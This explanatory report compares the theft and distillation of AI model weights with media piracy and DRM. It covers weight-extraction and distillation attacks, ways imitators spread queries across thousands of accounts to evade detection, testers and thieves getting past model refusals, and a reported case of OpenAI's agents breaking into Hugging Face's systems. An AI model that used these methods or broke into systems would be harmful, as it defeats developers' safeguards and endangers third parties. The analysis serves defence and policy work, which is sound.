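An incomplete copy of a mixture-of-experts model may also be usable. Many tokens don't need a given expert, and if some experts are missing, the software can send tokens to the remaining ones.

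An engineer who shrinks a model can test which layers or experts matter least before removing any, but a thief whose transfer stops early has only the parts that arrived. If the missing part includes the matrix that turns the last layer's output into scores for tokens, the model can't produce text until the thief has trained a replacement. A copy with half its layers missing may need so much retraining that an open-weight model would be a better starting point.

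Brown and colleagues' experiments give some support to the idea that fragments are hard to use. They examined a defence that Greenblatt also recommends, in which the developer regularly changes the stored weights without changing what the model does, as with the matrices A′ and B′ in the earlier example. Pieces that a thief takes at different times then don't fit together. They found that a thief can undo much of this mathematically, so the defence isn't sufficient by itself. But when they tried to make the recovered weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B work again, relearning the whole model at once was much harder than relearning a single layer, which needed only a few dozen training steps.

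A small fragment of a model's weights is probably of little use to a thief, but a nearly complete copy may be valuable. With a key, the developer can calculate how many missing bits would make guessing them infeasible, but no comparable calculation exists for weights. A developer who stops a transfer at 90% can't safely conclude that the model is still secret, because the thief may be able to make up for the missing weights by retraining, especially with access to the original model's answers, as in distillation.

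## Copies made from a model's outputs

Distillation, or training one model to imitate another's answers, is the closest equivalent to the analog hole in media. Encryption and egress caps do little to stop it, because the imitator uses only answers that the developer already sends to paying customers.

### Recording a film from the screen

A camera pointed at the screen may lose some of a film's sharpness and colour, but it records every scene in the time it takes to watch the film. Anyone can then copy the recording without further loss.

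People could copy a video cassette by connecting the player to a second recorder instead of a television, which captured the output much as a camera pointed at the screen would. From the mid-1980s, distributors tried to spoil such copies with Macrovision, a system that added pulses to the video signal. Most televisions ignored the pulses, but they disrupted the circuit that a recorder uses to adjust to its input. Pirates could buy a cheap box that removed the pulses, and some honest customers got a disturbed picture.

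### How a student model learns

Someone who records one answer from a model has only that answer. To get a working model, they have to record a great many answers and train a second model on them. Engineers call the second model the student and the original the teacher.

The student reads a question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its error on the token that the teacher actually wrote is

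error = −ln p

where p is the probability that the student gave to that token. At 20% the error is 1.61. The training software then nudges each of the student's weights in the direction that makes the error smaller, and if the probability rises to 60%, the error falls to 0.51. The imitator repeats this for every token of every answer. The student ends up answering much as the teacher does, but it has its own weights, and it can have a different size and design.

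A model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, is especially valuable to imitators because a student model can learn more from it than from the answer alone. If a mathematics problem has the answer 204, the bare answer gives the student one number to imitate, while a worked solution of 2,000 tokens gives it 2,000 targets and shows the method. Google once showed users the reasoning of its Gemini models and then hid it. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, considers fear of distillation a likely cause.

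The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task. The training software then makes the student more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning.

Copying a model from its outputs doesn't require access to the weight file. Even an enclave that hides the weights perfectly has to release the answers, because customers are paying for them. Suppose a rival collects 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Uncompressed, these take up about 33 GB, a sixtieth of the size of the two-terabyte weight file, and the developer has sent them out as ordinary traffic. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they cost the rival $240,000.

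### What the imitator ends up with

A recording of a film is a copy of the film itself, but a distilled model is a new model that someone had to train. Besides the original model's outputs, the imitator needs computing power and an already capable student model, either an open-weight one or one of their own. The student usually ends up weaker than the teacher and tends to be uneven, because it learns most about the subjects the imitator asked about. Someone who steals the weights gets the teacher itself, without having to train a student.

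A pirate's recording can't improve on the film, but a company can train a model on the outputs of several others, add its own training, and perhaps outperform each of them at some task.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested how much of a model's ability can be passed on through its outputs. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes training smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, the company's 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. On a set of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on the examples scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. When DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers, it scored 47.0%. DeepSeek could see everything R1 wrote, but a rival querying a hosted model usually can't see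 all of that model's output.

Training on another model's outputs can take surprisingly little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. The model solved 8 of 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 after it. It had probably learned most of the mathematics already, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length. With only 30 problems, chance could also account for a few of the additional correct answers.

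Older work found imitation less effective. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the imitations competitive with ChatGPT, but the imitations had mainly learned its style, and they closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the collected answers barely covered. These results don't contradict the later ones, which came from training models on worked solutions and testing them on the same kind of problem. All three studies are poor evidence on whether skill at long programming projects, now a large part of a frontier model's value, can be copied from outputs as easily as skill at competition mathematics.

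### When queries revealed real weights

Researchers have also recovered some of a model's actual weights by querying it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in fees. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

The attack worked because the last layer turns a short list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Babbage, the list had 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary had tens of thousands of tokens. The scores therefore can't vary freely, and an attacker can use the pattern in them to recover the matrix that produced them, up to an unknown invertible matrix like R in the earlier example with A′ and B′.

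OpenAI and Google responded by restricting the features that had exposed the scores in such detail, which also removed some options for legitimate developers. The attack did not recover weights from the deeper layers. In Llama-3-8B, the matrix it targets holds about 525 million weights, or 7% of the total. The attack is now mainly of historical interest, but the restrictions do not stop distillation, which needs only the model's text.

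### What Anthropic alleges

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers who spread requests over large networks of accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it mainly sought, according to Anthropic |
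|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in many-step tasks, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in many-step tasks |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. DeepSeek's share still has value, because it contains 150 times as many examples as Muennighoff and colleagues used.

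Anthropic attributes the campaigns with "high confidence" on the basis of IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for stricter export controls on chips. It could tell from its records who sent the questions, but not what happened to the answers or how much they improved a model. The evidence on this is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and found that the timing matched the company's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

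eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a later, larger allegation. In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, to people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory. Other developers report similar activity, including Google, which has described a case with 100,000 queries to Gemini (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

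### The American advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed the campaigns.

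The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak. A few billion tokens is a tiny fraction of the 7 trillion Alibaba used to train Qwen2-7B, but a tiny fraction can still matter a great deal late in training, as the 1,000 examples in *s1* did. The number of tokens therefore doesn't show whether distillation was central to the companies' development.

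Some details of the agencies' account can't be right. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed.

| Release of the American model | Models in the agencies' list for DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini" (if this means GPT-4o mini) |
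| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, "GPT-4 Nano" (apparently GPT-4.1 nano) |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 |
| August and September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

At most three of the twelve models could have contributed to the original R1. DeepSeek published revised versions of V3 and R1 during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those as well. That would explain the second row of the table, but the models in the last row came out after the period the agencies give. The agencies make a similar mistake with MiniMax when they connect its M2 with Gemini 3 Pro. M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim can hold only for a later version of M2.

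DeepSeek may still have distilled OpenAI's models despite the errors in the list. GPT-4o was available in time, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024. But the list is not evidence of how the original R1 got its abilities. It also weakens the agencies' criticism of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as V3's training cost. The agencies call the figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data, but at least nine of the listed models came out too late to supply data for the version of V3 that the figure covers.

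The timeline for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more plausible, though tight. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on data from Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* (Gokce, 2026) reports that by 22 July a White House official was accusing Moonshot of using Fable to develop K3. Six weeks is enough time to refine an existing model with Fable's answers, but hardly enough to build one from scratch.

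### Denials, and the defence that everyone does it

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that distillation is a neutral technique used by companies everywhere and that some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not distillation.

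The ministry's reply denies the facts and argues that the conduct would be normal anyway. The second argument has some force. Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. American companies have apparently distilled one another's models too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted using OpenAI's outputs to train models at his company xAI. Its source is an announcement by OpenAI, his opponent in the case.

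The dispute is about permission. An American company doesn't need false accounts to distil a Chinese model that its maker has published for anyone to use. Nor does a Chinese company need them to distil an American model published the same way, so the agencies weaken their case by including GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, among those that Moonshot distilled. But if Anthropic is right, answers were collected from Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, against the terms of service.

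Critics reply that the American developers didn't always ask permission either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes a sceptical reaction online and notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The criticism is fair as a point about consistency, but it doesn't bear on whether the campaigns took place.

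### Finding the imitators among the customers

The three agencies recommend that developers monitor accounts, subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected imitators, and share information with one another. All of these measures require developers to identify imitators among many paying customers, which is difficult because a single request from an imitator can look ordinary.

Spreading the work over many accounts makes distillation harder to detect. In the Alibaba case, 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days and 25,000 accounts come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could match. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and thousands of variations on one narrow request. It says one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests from other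 customers.

Even a good detector will mostly catch honest people if imitators are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has 10 million accounts and that imitators run 25,000 of them. A detector that spots 90% of the imitators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag

- 22,500 imitators' accounts
- 99,750 honest accounts

so that about four in five suspects are innocent. To bring this down to one in ten, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about one honest account in 4,000. A developer can tolerate many false alarms if a person looks into each one before anything happens to the customer. It can tolerate far fewer if the software acts by itself.

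SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists ways the agencies suggest altering answers to suspected imitators: shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of argument, and variations in style. The agencies advise developers to tell legitimate safety researchers about these changes but not suspected imitators, who would otherwise switch accounts. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly flagged would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

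Altered answers have both of Macrovision's weaknesses. The agencies say that the Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. Milder alterations also achieve less, because a student model can still learn from a correct solution reached by another route. To make the answers useless for training, a developer must accept more harm to the customers it has wrongly suspected.

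Some restrictions apply to all customers, so the provider does not have to decide which ones to suspect. Anthropic now stops new accounts on several of its models from editing the earlier parts of a conversation around the model's recorded reasoning. On its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models, it stops all accounts from doing so. Anthropic describes such editing as a common technique for distillation but acknowledges that it also has legitimate uses, which programmers now have to handle another way. The inconvenience to each customer is small, and customers can at least see it.

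Sharing information could help developers and cloud companies detect a network that spreads its requests over several of them and may look harmless to each. SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't specify who would organise the exchange or what legal protection the participants would have. Honest customers would lose some privacy, since more companies would see data about how those customers use the models.

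It isn't clear how well the defences work. Just Security reports that imitators replaced banned accounts within hours, and argues that technical measures can't deter companies that face almost no penalty for trying. Uren expected the White House's April 2026 plans to make some difference but not to stop the Chinese laboratories. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, said that Z.AI had missed the planned date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards had become more effective. Only one source gave this explanation, and Z.AI also faced new limits on its access to computing power. If the explanation is true, it also supports the agencies, since better safeguards could hardly delay a company that didn't depend on distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings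 Institution told VOA that such safeguards mainly affect the refinement of models between major releases, while limits on computing power affect the large training runs behind new flagships.

All these defences depend on the developer seeing the questions. When the model runs in the developer's own data centre, the developer can see them and can slow down or close an account. When it runs on a customer's servers, the developer sees only the usage data that the contract and the software provide. Someone who runs a model offline on their own phone or laptop can question it continuously without anyone noticing, though models that small are rarely worth imitating.

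## How long a leak does harm

Nobody can withdraw a film or a set of weights once strangers have copied it. The harm from a leaked film usually fades as audiences lose interest. A developer's commercial loss from leaked weights also fades, because rivals catch up, but criminals may be able to misuse the model for much longer.

### Games in their first twelve weeks

Some of the clearest evidence on how quickly piracy losses fade comes from computer games. Many publishers protect their PC games with Denuvo, a DRM program from Irdeto. William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

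Crackers broke some of these games in the first week and others much later. Volckmann treated the timing as random (as quoted by TweakTown), so he could compare sales of a cracked game with sales of similar games not yet cracked. He used the numbers of user reviews and players on Steam as a proxy for sales.

A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, while a crack after six weeks cost about 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. heise online's *Games* reports that a crack after twelve weeks made practically no difference because so little revenue was left to earn. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove the DRM at that point with minimal losses. Press accounts differ on the average loss. Slashdot gives 19%, while heise online gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

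A simple rule roughly fits these results:

revenue lost = share of sales lost to piracy × share of revenue still to come

Suppose piracy takes 20% of sales from the day of the crack onward, and the revenue still to come halves every three weeks. A crack on the first day then costs 20% of total revenue, one after six weeks costs 5%, and one after twelve weeks costs 1.25%.

The study's comparison could understate the loss if crackers target the most popular games first, because the timing of cracks would then not be random. Reviews also don't show what buyers paid, and publishers often cut prices after the first few months. But the general pattern is plausible, since most people who are keen on a new game buy it early.

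### Denuvo in 2026

Denuvo no longer reliably protects games during those first weeks. In spring 2026, HotHardware described reports that pirates could crack or bypass every single-player Denuvo game except those for virtual reality, some within hours of release. TechSpot names *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* among the major releases that pirates cracked or bypassed within a few hours.

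Most of these were bypasses, which leave the DRM in the game and deceive it from outside. Tom's Hardware points out that to use one, players have to switch off almost every low-level security feature in Windows, which it calls an exceedingly poor idea. Outlook Respawn reports that some players avoid bypasses for this reason. It also credits one cracker with a conventional crack of *Resident Evil Requiem* within weeks of launch, which players can use without switching those features off.

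Volckmann's 20% may be too high for a game that pirates can only bypass, because fewer people will take the risk. His data also end before these bypasses appeared. Irdeto was working on a countermeasure in March 2026, according to TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks*. If the countermeasure restores even a few weeks of protection, it will save publishers much of the money at stake.

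### Films before and after release

Cinema films also earn most of their money early, and the worst time for a leak is before the premiere. *The Dual Impact of Movie Piracy on Box-Office Revenue* (Ma, Montgomery and Smith, 2016) cites a 2014 study by Ma and others, *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Pre-Release Movie Piracy*, which found that such leaks cut ticket sales by 19% compared with piracy that begins only after release.

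Researchers disagree about piracy after release. Lu, Wang and Bendle (2020), in *Does Piracy Create Online Word of Mouth?*, argue that pirates who discuss a film online can attract paying viewers. They found that piracy after release was associated with about 3% higher ticket sales, while piracy before release was associated with an 11% fall in revenue, according to Terry College of Business' *Digital buccaneers boost box office bang*. To check this, they studied the period after Swedish police shut down the piracy site Pirate Bay in 2014, when online discussion of films and ticket sales both fell.

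Ma and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about piracy after release. They built a statistical model of how people hear about a film, watch it in a cinema or as a pirated copy, and then recommend it or warn others against it. Using American releases from 2006 to 2008, they estimated that ticket revenue would have been 15% higher without any piracy during the cinema run, and that word of mouth from pirates was worth only about 1.5%.

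Both estimates are uncertain. Lu and colleagues call their study descriptive, so other causes could explain part of the 3%, and the 15% depends on assumptions about how viewers behave. It is also hard to say how many pirates would otherwise have paid. Ma and colleagues cite surveys in which each pirated viewing replaced about one paid viewing among American students but only 0.14 among Chinese students. Both groups agree that early leaks do the most damage, which matches the results for games.

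### How long a model stays ahead

A model's commercial life depends on how quickly competitors release better or cheaper ones, whereas a game loses value because most interested buyers already have it.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and tracks which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen more models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks and at most 98 days. Some of these changes in the lead came from score differences too small to be statistically meaningful, and ignoring them would moderately lengthen several leads.

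A model that is no longer the best may still keep customers who prefer its price or whose software already works with it. How long a leak does harm depends more on when people can legally download an equally good model than on when a better one appears, since few companies would then have a reason to run a stolen model.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated this delay at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. To judge this, they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the comparisons.

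This test is lenient. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the margins of error overlap so widely that the two may well count as equal under this test. If the open-weight model must score higher, the delay grows to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

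Four months is about 17 weeks, somewhat longer than the twelve weeks that matter for a game. Distillation is one possible reason the lead isn't longer. The four months run from the model's release, so weights that leak three months after release may be ahead of anything free for only another month. Weights stolen three months before release could be ahead for seven months, so the earliest leaks are the most valuable to the thief, as with films.

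A few months can still be worth a great deal. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks, including coding, that brought Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Four months at that rate comes to about $22 billion. A leak would take only part of this, since companies may avoid stolen software and would need their own hardware to run it. But customers were evidently willing to pay a lot for models that were only months ahead of free ones.

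### What the average leaves out

An open-weight model can match a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) on average across many tests and still be well behind at a particular task. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their makers can't see in advance. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and a thief inside their systems might take an unreleased one.

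The delay seems to be longer for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, with older closed models. AISI used 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks that a model had to attack on its own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives results for cyberattacks and for an unrelated skill, assembling IKEA furniture from pictures.

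| What the researchers compared | Delay of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average of many tests, lenient rule | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Average of many tests, higher score required | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Epoch's own cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

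AISI treats its result for the long attacks as weaker evidence than its result for short tasks, because it had fewer long attacks. It had previously measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025, so the delay appears to have shortened.

The next gap between closed and open-weight models could be wider. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI's results don't show whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. Someone who steals a model just after such a jump may keep an advantage for longer than the averages suggest.

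### Misuse of a leaked model

A leaked film mainly harms the people who sell it, but leaked weights can also harm people who have never dealt with the developer, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help.

The developer of a hosted model can block dangerous requests, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI explains that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. The model may still refuse some harmful requests, but a thief can retrain it to stop refusing, as Nevo noted. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals with little effort. AISI is writing about models that developers publish on purpose, but the same applies to stolen weights that someone posts online.

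A leaked model can also become more dangerous over time. People can train it further for a particular purpose or write better software to direct it. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models it tested, and says it probably slightly underestimated what they can do. Computing power tends to get cheaper, so more people can afford to run a large model a few years after it leaks.

For these reasons AISI calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible". That is true of the copies, but not everything people later do with them results from the leak, because some of those people could have done the same with a model that anyone can legally download.

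### What a leak adds to free models

To judge how long a leak does harm, we have to subtract the harm that would have happened anyway:

harm due to the leak = harm with the leaked model available − harm with only the free models available

If someone had leaked the weights of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when it came out in February 2026, criminals would have had a better tool for the next few months than any they could download legally. In June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks. But on a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. By then, the leak would therefore have given criminals little extra help with short tasks, but some with long ones.

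GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to use. AISI puts the price of one long simulated attack at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. Someone with stolen Opus weights wouldn't pay Anthropic's price, but would have to find hardware for the model and run it without Anthropic's support.

Free models can already do considerable harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 turned Firefox patches into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the patches. A leak of another model with similar skill would add little to this danger.

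A leak of a small model from a phone or laptop is likely to do little harm, even at first. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. A thief who extracts a small model from an app can probably find a free one that is at least as good. A leak of a large model from a customer's premises could do more harm if the model is better than any free one.

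When a free model catches up with a leaked one, that doesn't undo the damage criminals have already done. If they steal a hospital's records in the second month after a leak, the records are still stolen when a free model catches up in the fourth. AISI also describes the delay before open-weight models catch up as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. A leak at the start of that period takes away time defenders were counting on, because attackers get the same abilities at once.

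People disagree about whether open access helps attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The critic's point is stronger for a sudden leak, because defenders get no warning and may hesitate to use stolen software.

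### If the most dangerous models stay closed

The argument so far assumes that someone eventually publishes an equally capable model. If developers never openly release models above a certain level of danger, a leak could do harm for many years. Criminals would keep using the leaked copy because they could get nothing else as good.

It isn't clear that developers will hold back in this way. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. So far the most dangerous models have been closed, but open-weight developers have been catching up within months. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models didn't cover open-weight ones as of August 2026. A policy of holding back would also have to include developers in other countries, since people everywhere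 can download what any one of them publishes.

If a developer publishes an equally dangerous model, the old leak matters little, but only because everyone can now get one, and the total harm may well rise. The more successfully developers and governments keep dangerous models closed, the more harm a single theft can do, and the more it is worth spending to protect the weights.

Even without a free equivalent, the danger may fade as defences improve. An old model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less useful to criminals once newer models have helped to repair most of the flaws it can find. Those repairs could take years to reach hospitals and small companies that seldom update their systems. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would probably stay dangerous for longer, because no software update can protect people against such a weapon. AISI's measurements cover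 only cyberattacks, so they don't show how quickly open-weight models catch up in biology.

### Research in secret

Someone who watches a stolen film in private costs the studio at most the price of a ticket. A state that runs a stolen model in private can do far more harm, even if it never sells access or attacks anyone directly. It can use the model to design weapons, look for software flaws or develop better models of its own.

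What the state learns in this way stays useful after the stolen model is out of date. Suppose, with invented figures, that a research group works 1.5 times as fast with the stolen model as with no model at all, and 1.3 times as fast with the best free one. Over four months it does

4 × 1.5 = 6 months' work with the stolen model

4 × 1.3 = 5.2 months' work with the free one

so the theft gains it 0.8 months. This is modest, and other laboratories are speeding up their work in the same way, including the one that lost the weights. But the gain doesn't vanish when a free model catches up. If the group is working on AI, it may also use the results to speed up its later research.

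The gain grows if the state can steal repeatedly. The SolarWinds intruders had access for about 14 months, long enough for several models to take the lead in turn. A state that copied each new model over that time would always be ahead of the free models, and under the same invented figures it would gain 2.8 months of extra progress. The head start would be larger if the state stole models before their release, or if the developer never released them.

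A secret theft also misleads defenders. They may plan on having four to seven months before attackers match the abilities of the best closed models, when the state that stole one already has them. Any software flaws the state finds in the meantime will remain useful to it until someone else finds and fixes them, however old the stolen model is by then.

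## What the owner can do after a leak

When a Blu-ray player's keys leak, AACS LA can revoke them so they won't open later discs. The developer of a stolen model can't revoke the thief's copy, but it can protect files the thief hasn't opened, try to find out whose copy leaked, release a better model, and go to court.

### Excluding one player out of eight

A disc player may never go online, so a publisher can't count on sending it new keys. The disc has to carry whatever is needed to exclude a compromised player. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech describe two ways to do this in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*. The simpler one is easy to explain with eight players.

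The licensing body arranges the players along the bottom of a tree and creates a key for every point in it, 15 in all. Each player receives the four keys on the path from its own position to the top. Player 3, for example, gets

- a key that all eight players hold
- a key for players 1 to 4
- a key for players 3 and 4
- a key of its own

Until a key leaks, the publisher encrypts each disc's media key once, under the key that all eight players hold. If attackers extract player 3's four keys, the publisher has to stop using them. It then encrypts each new disc's media key three times, under the key shared by players 5 to 8, the key shared by players 1 and 2, and player 4's own key. Every player except player 3 holds one of these three keys.

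Excluding one player out of N takes log₂ N encryptions, so even with two billion players it would take only 31, or 496 bytes on the disc. Excluding r players takes at most

r × log₂(N/r) encryptions

AACS uses the other method, which needs less space on the disc but more keys in each player. A player can calculate every key in the tree except those on its own path. To exclude player 3, the publisher encrypts the media key once, under the key at player 3's position in the tree, which every player but player 3 can calculate. According to AACS LA, the method takes an average of 1.28 encryptions per excluded player. Naor and colleagues estimated that, with this method, the three megabytes set aside for exclusions on DVD Audio discs would be enough to exclude 250,000 devices, compared with about 10,000 under the system then in use.

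AACS can also distribute revocations on new discs. A PC's disc drive stores the newest list of revoked player programs it has read, so inserting a new disc can make the drive reject a compromised program.

Pay-television companies have an easier task because they can send new keys to their customers' smartcards. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* describes a system called Eurocrypt that could exclude one of ten million subscribers and give the rest a new master key with fewer than 50 messages.

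### What revocation cost in practice

After attackers extracted keys from WinDVD, a PC video player, its owner Corel issued an update on 6 April 2007. *HD DVD Blu-ray protection in question after attacks* reports that HD DVDs issued after 23 April would not play on the old version. CITP counted about three months between the first player key appearing online and the first discs that rejected the leaked keys. Much of the delay came from the licence, which gave manufacturers 90 days' notice before a revocation.

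AACS LA couldn't exclude the attackers' copy of WinDVD without also affecting honest customers, because copies of a player program can share one set of keys. Fox News (2015) reports that new discs carried instructions that prevented older versions of the software from playing them until customers installed the update.

After revocation, the leaked keys still open discs that people have already bought, and CITP's *AACS* (2007) points out that revocation can make matters worse. An attacker may keep a player's device keys secret and publish only the title keys of selected films. If AACS LA then revokes the device keys, the attacker no longer has a reason to hide them and may publish them, which opens every older disc.

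Suppose that 400 older films are still secure, that the attacker would open 40 new ones over the next year, and that protecting an old film is worth one unit and protecting a new one is worth five. Revoking the keys would then save 40 × 5 = 200 units but put 400 at risk, so AACS LA should not revoke them. It should revoke them if protecting a new film is worth more than ten times as much as protecting an old one. Films earn most of their money early, which favours revocation. CITP predicted that attackers would learn to release title keys just slowly enough to avoid revocation.

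Pay-television companies could respond faster. By the middle of 1995, according to Anderson, Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate smartcards, and pirates could copy a new card within months. Replacing every card cost several dollars per subscriber, so the operators looked for small differences between genuine and pirate cards, then broadcast calculations that made only the pirate cards produce the wrong keys. This worked because people watching pirated channels still depended on the broadcaster's signal, and their cards had to supply a new key about every half second.

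### Changing the key to a weight file

Changing keys after a break-in helps a developer only if the thief doesn't yet have both the encrypted weight file and the key that opens it.

| What the thief has | What the developer can do | What stays at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The key, but no weight file | Encrypt the weights under a new key and delete the old encrypted copies | Any old copy that survives, for example in a backup |
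| The encrypted file, but no key | Destroy every copy of the old key | The thief's file, if a copy of the key survives |
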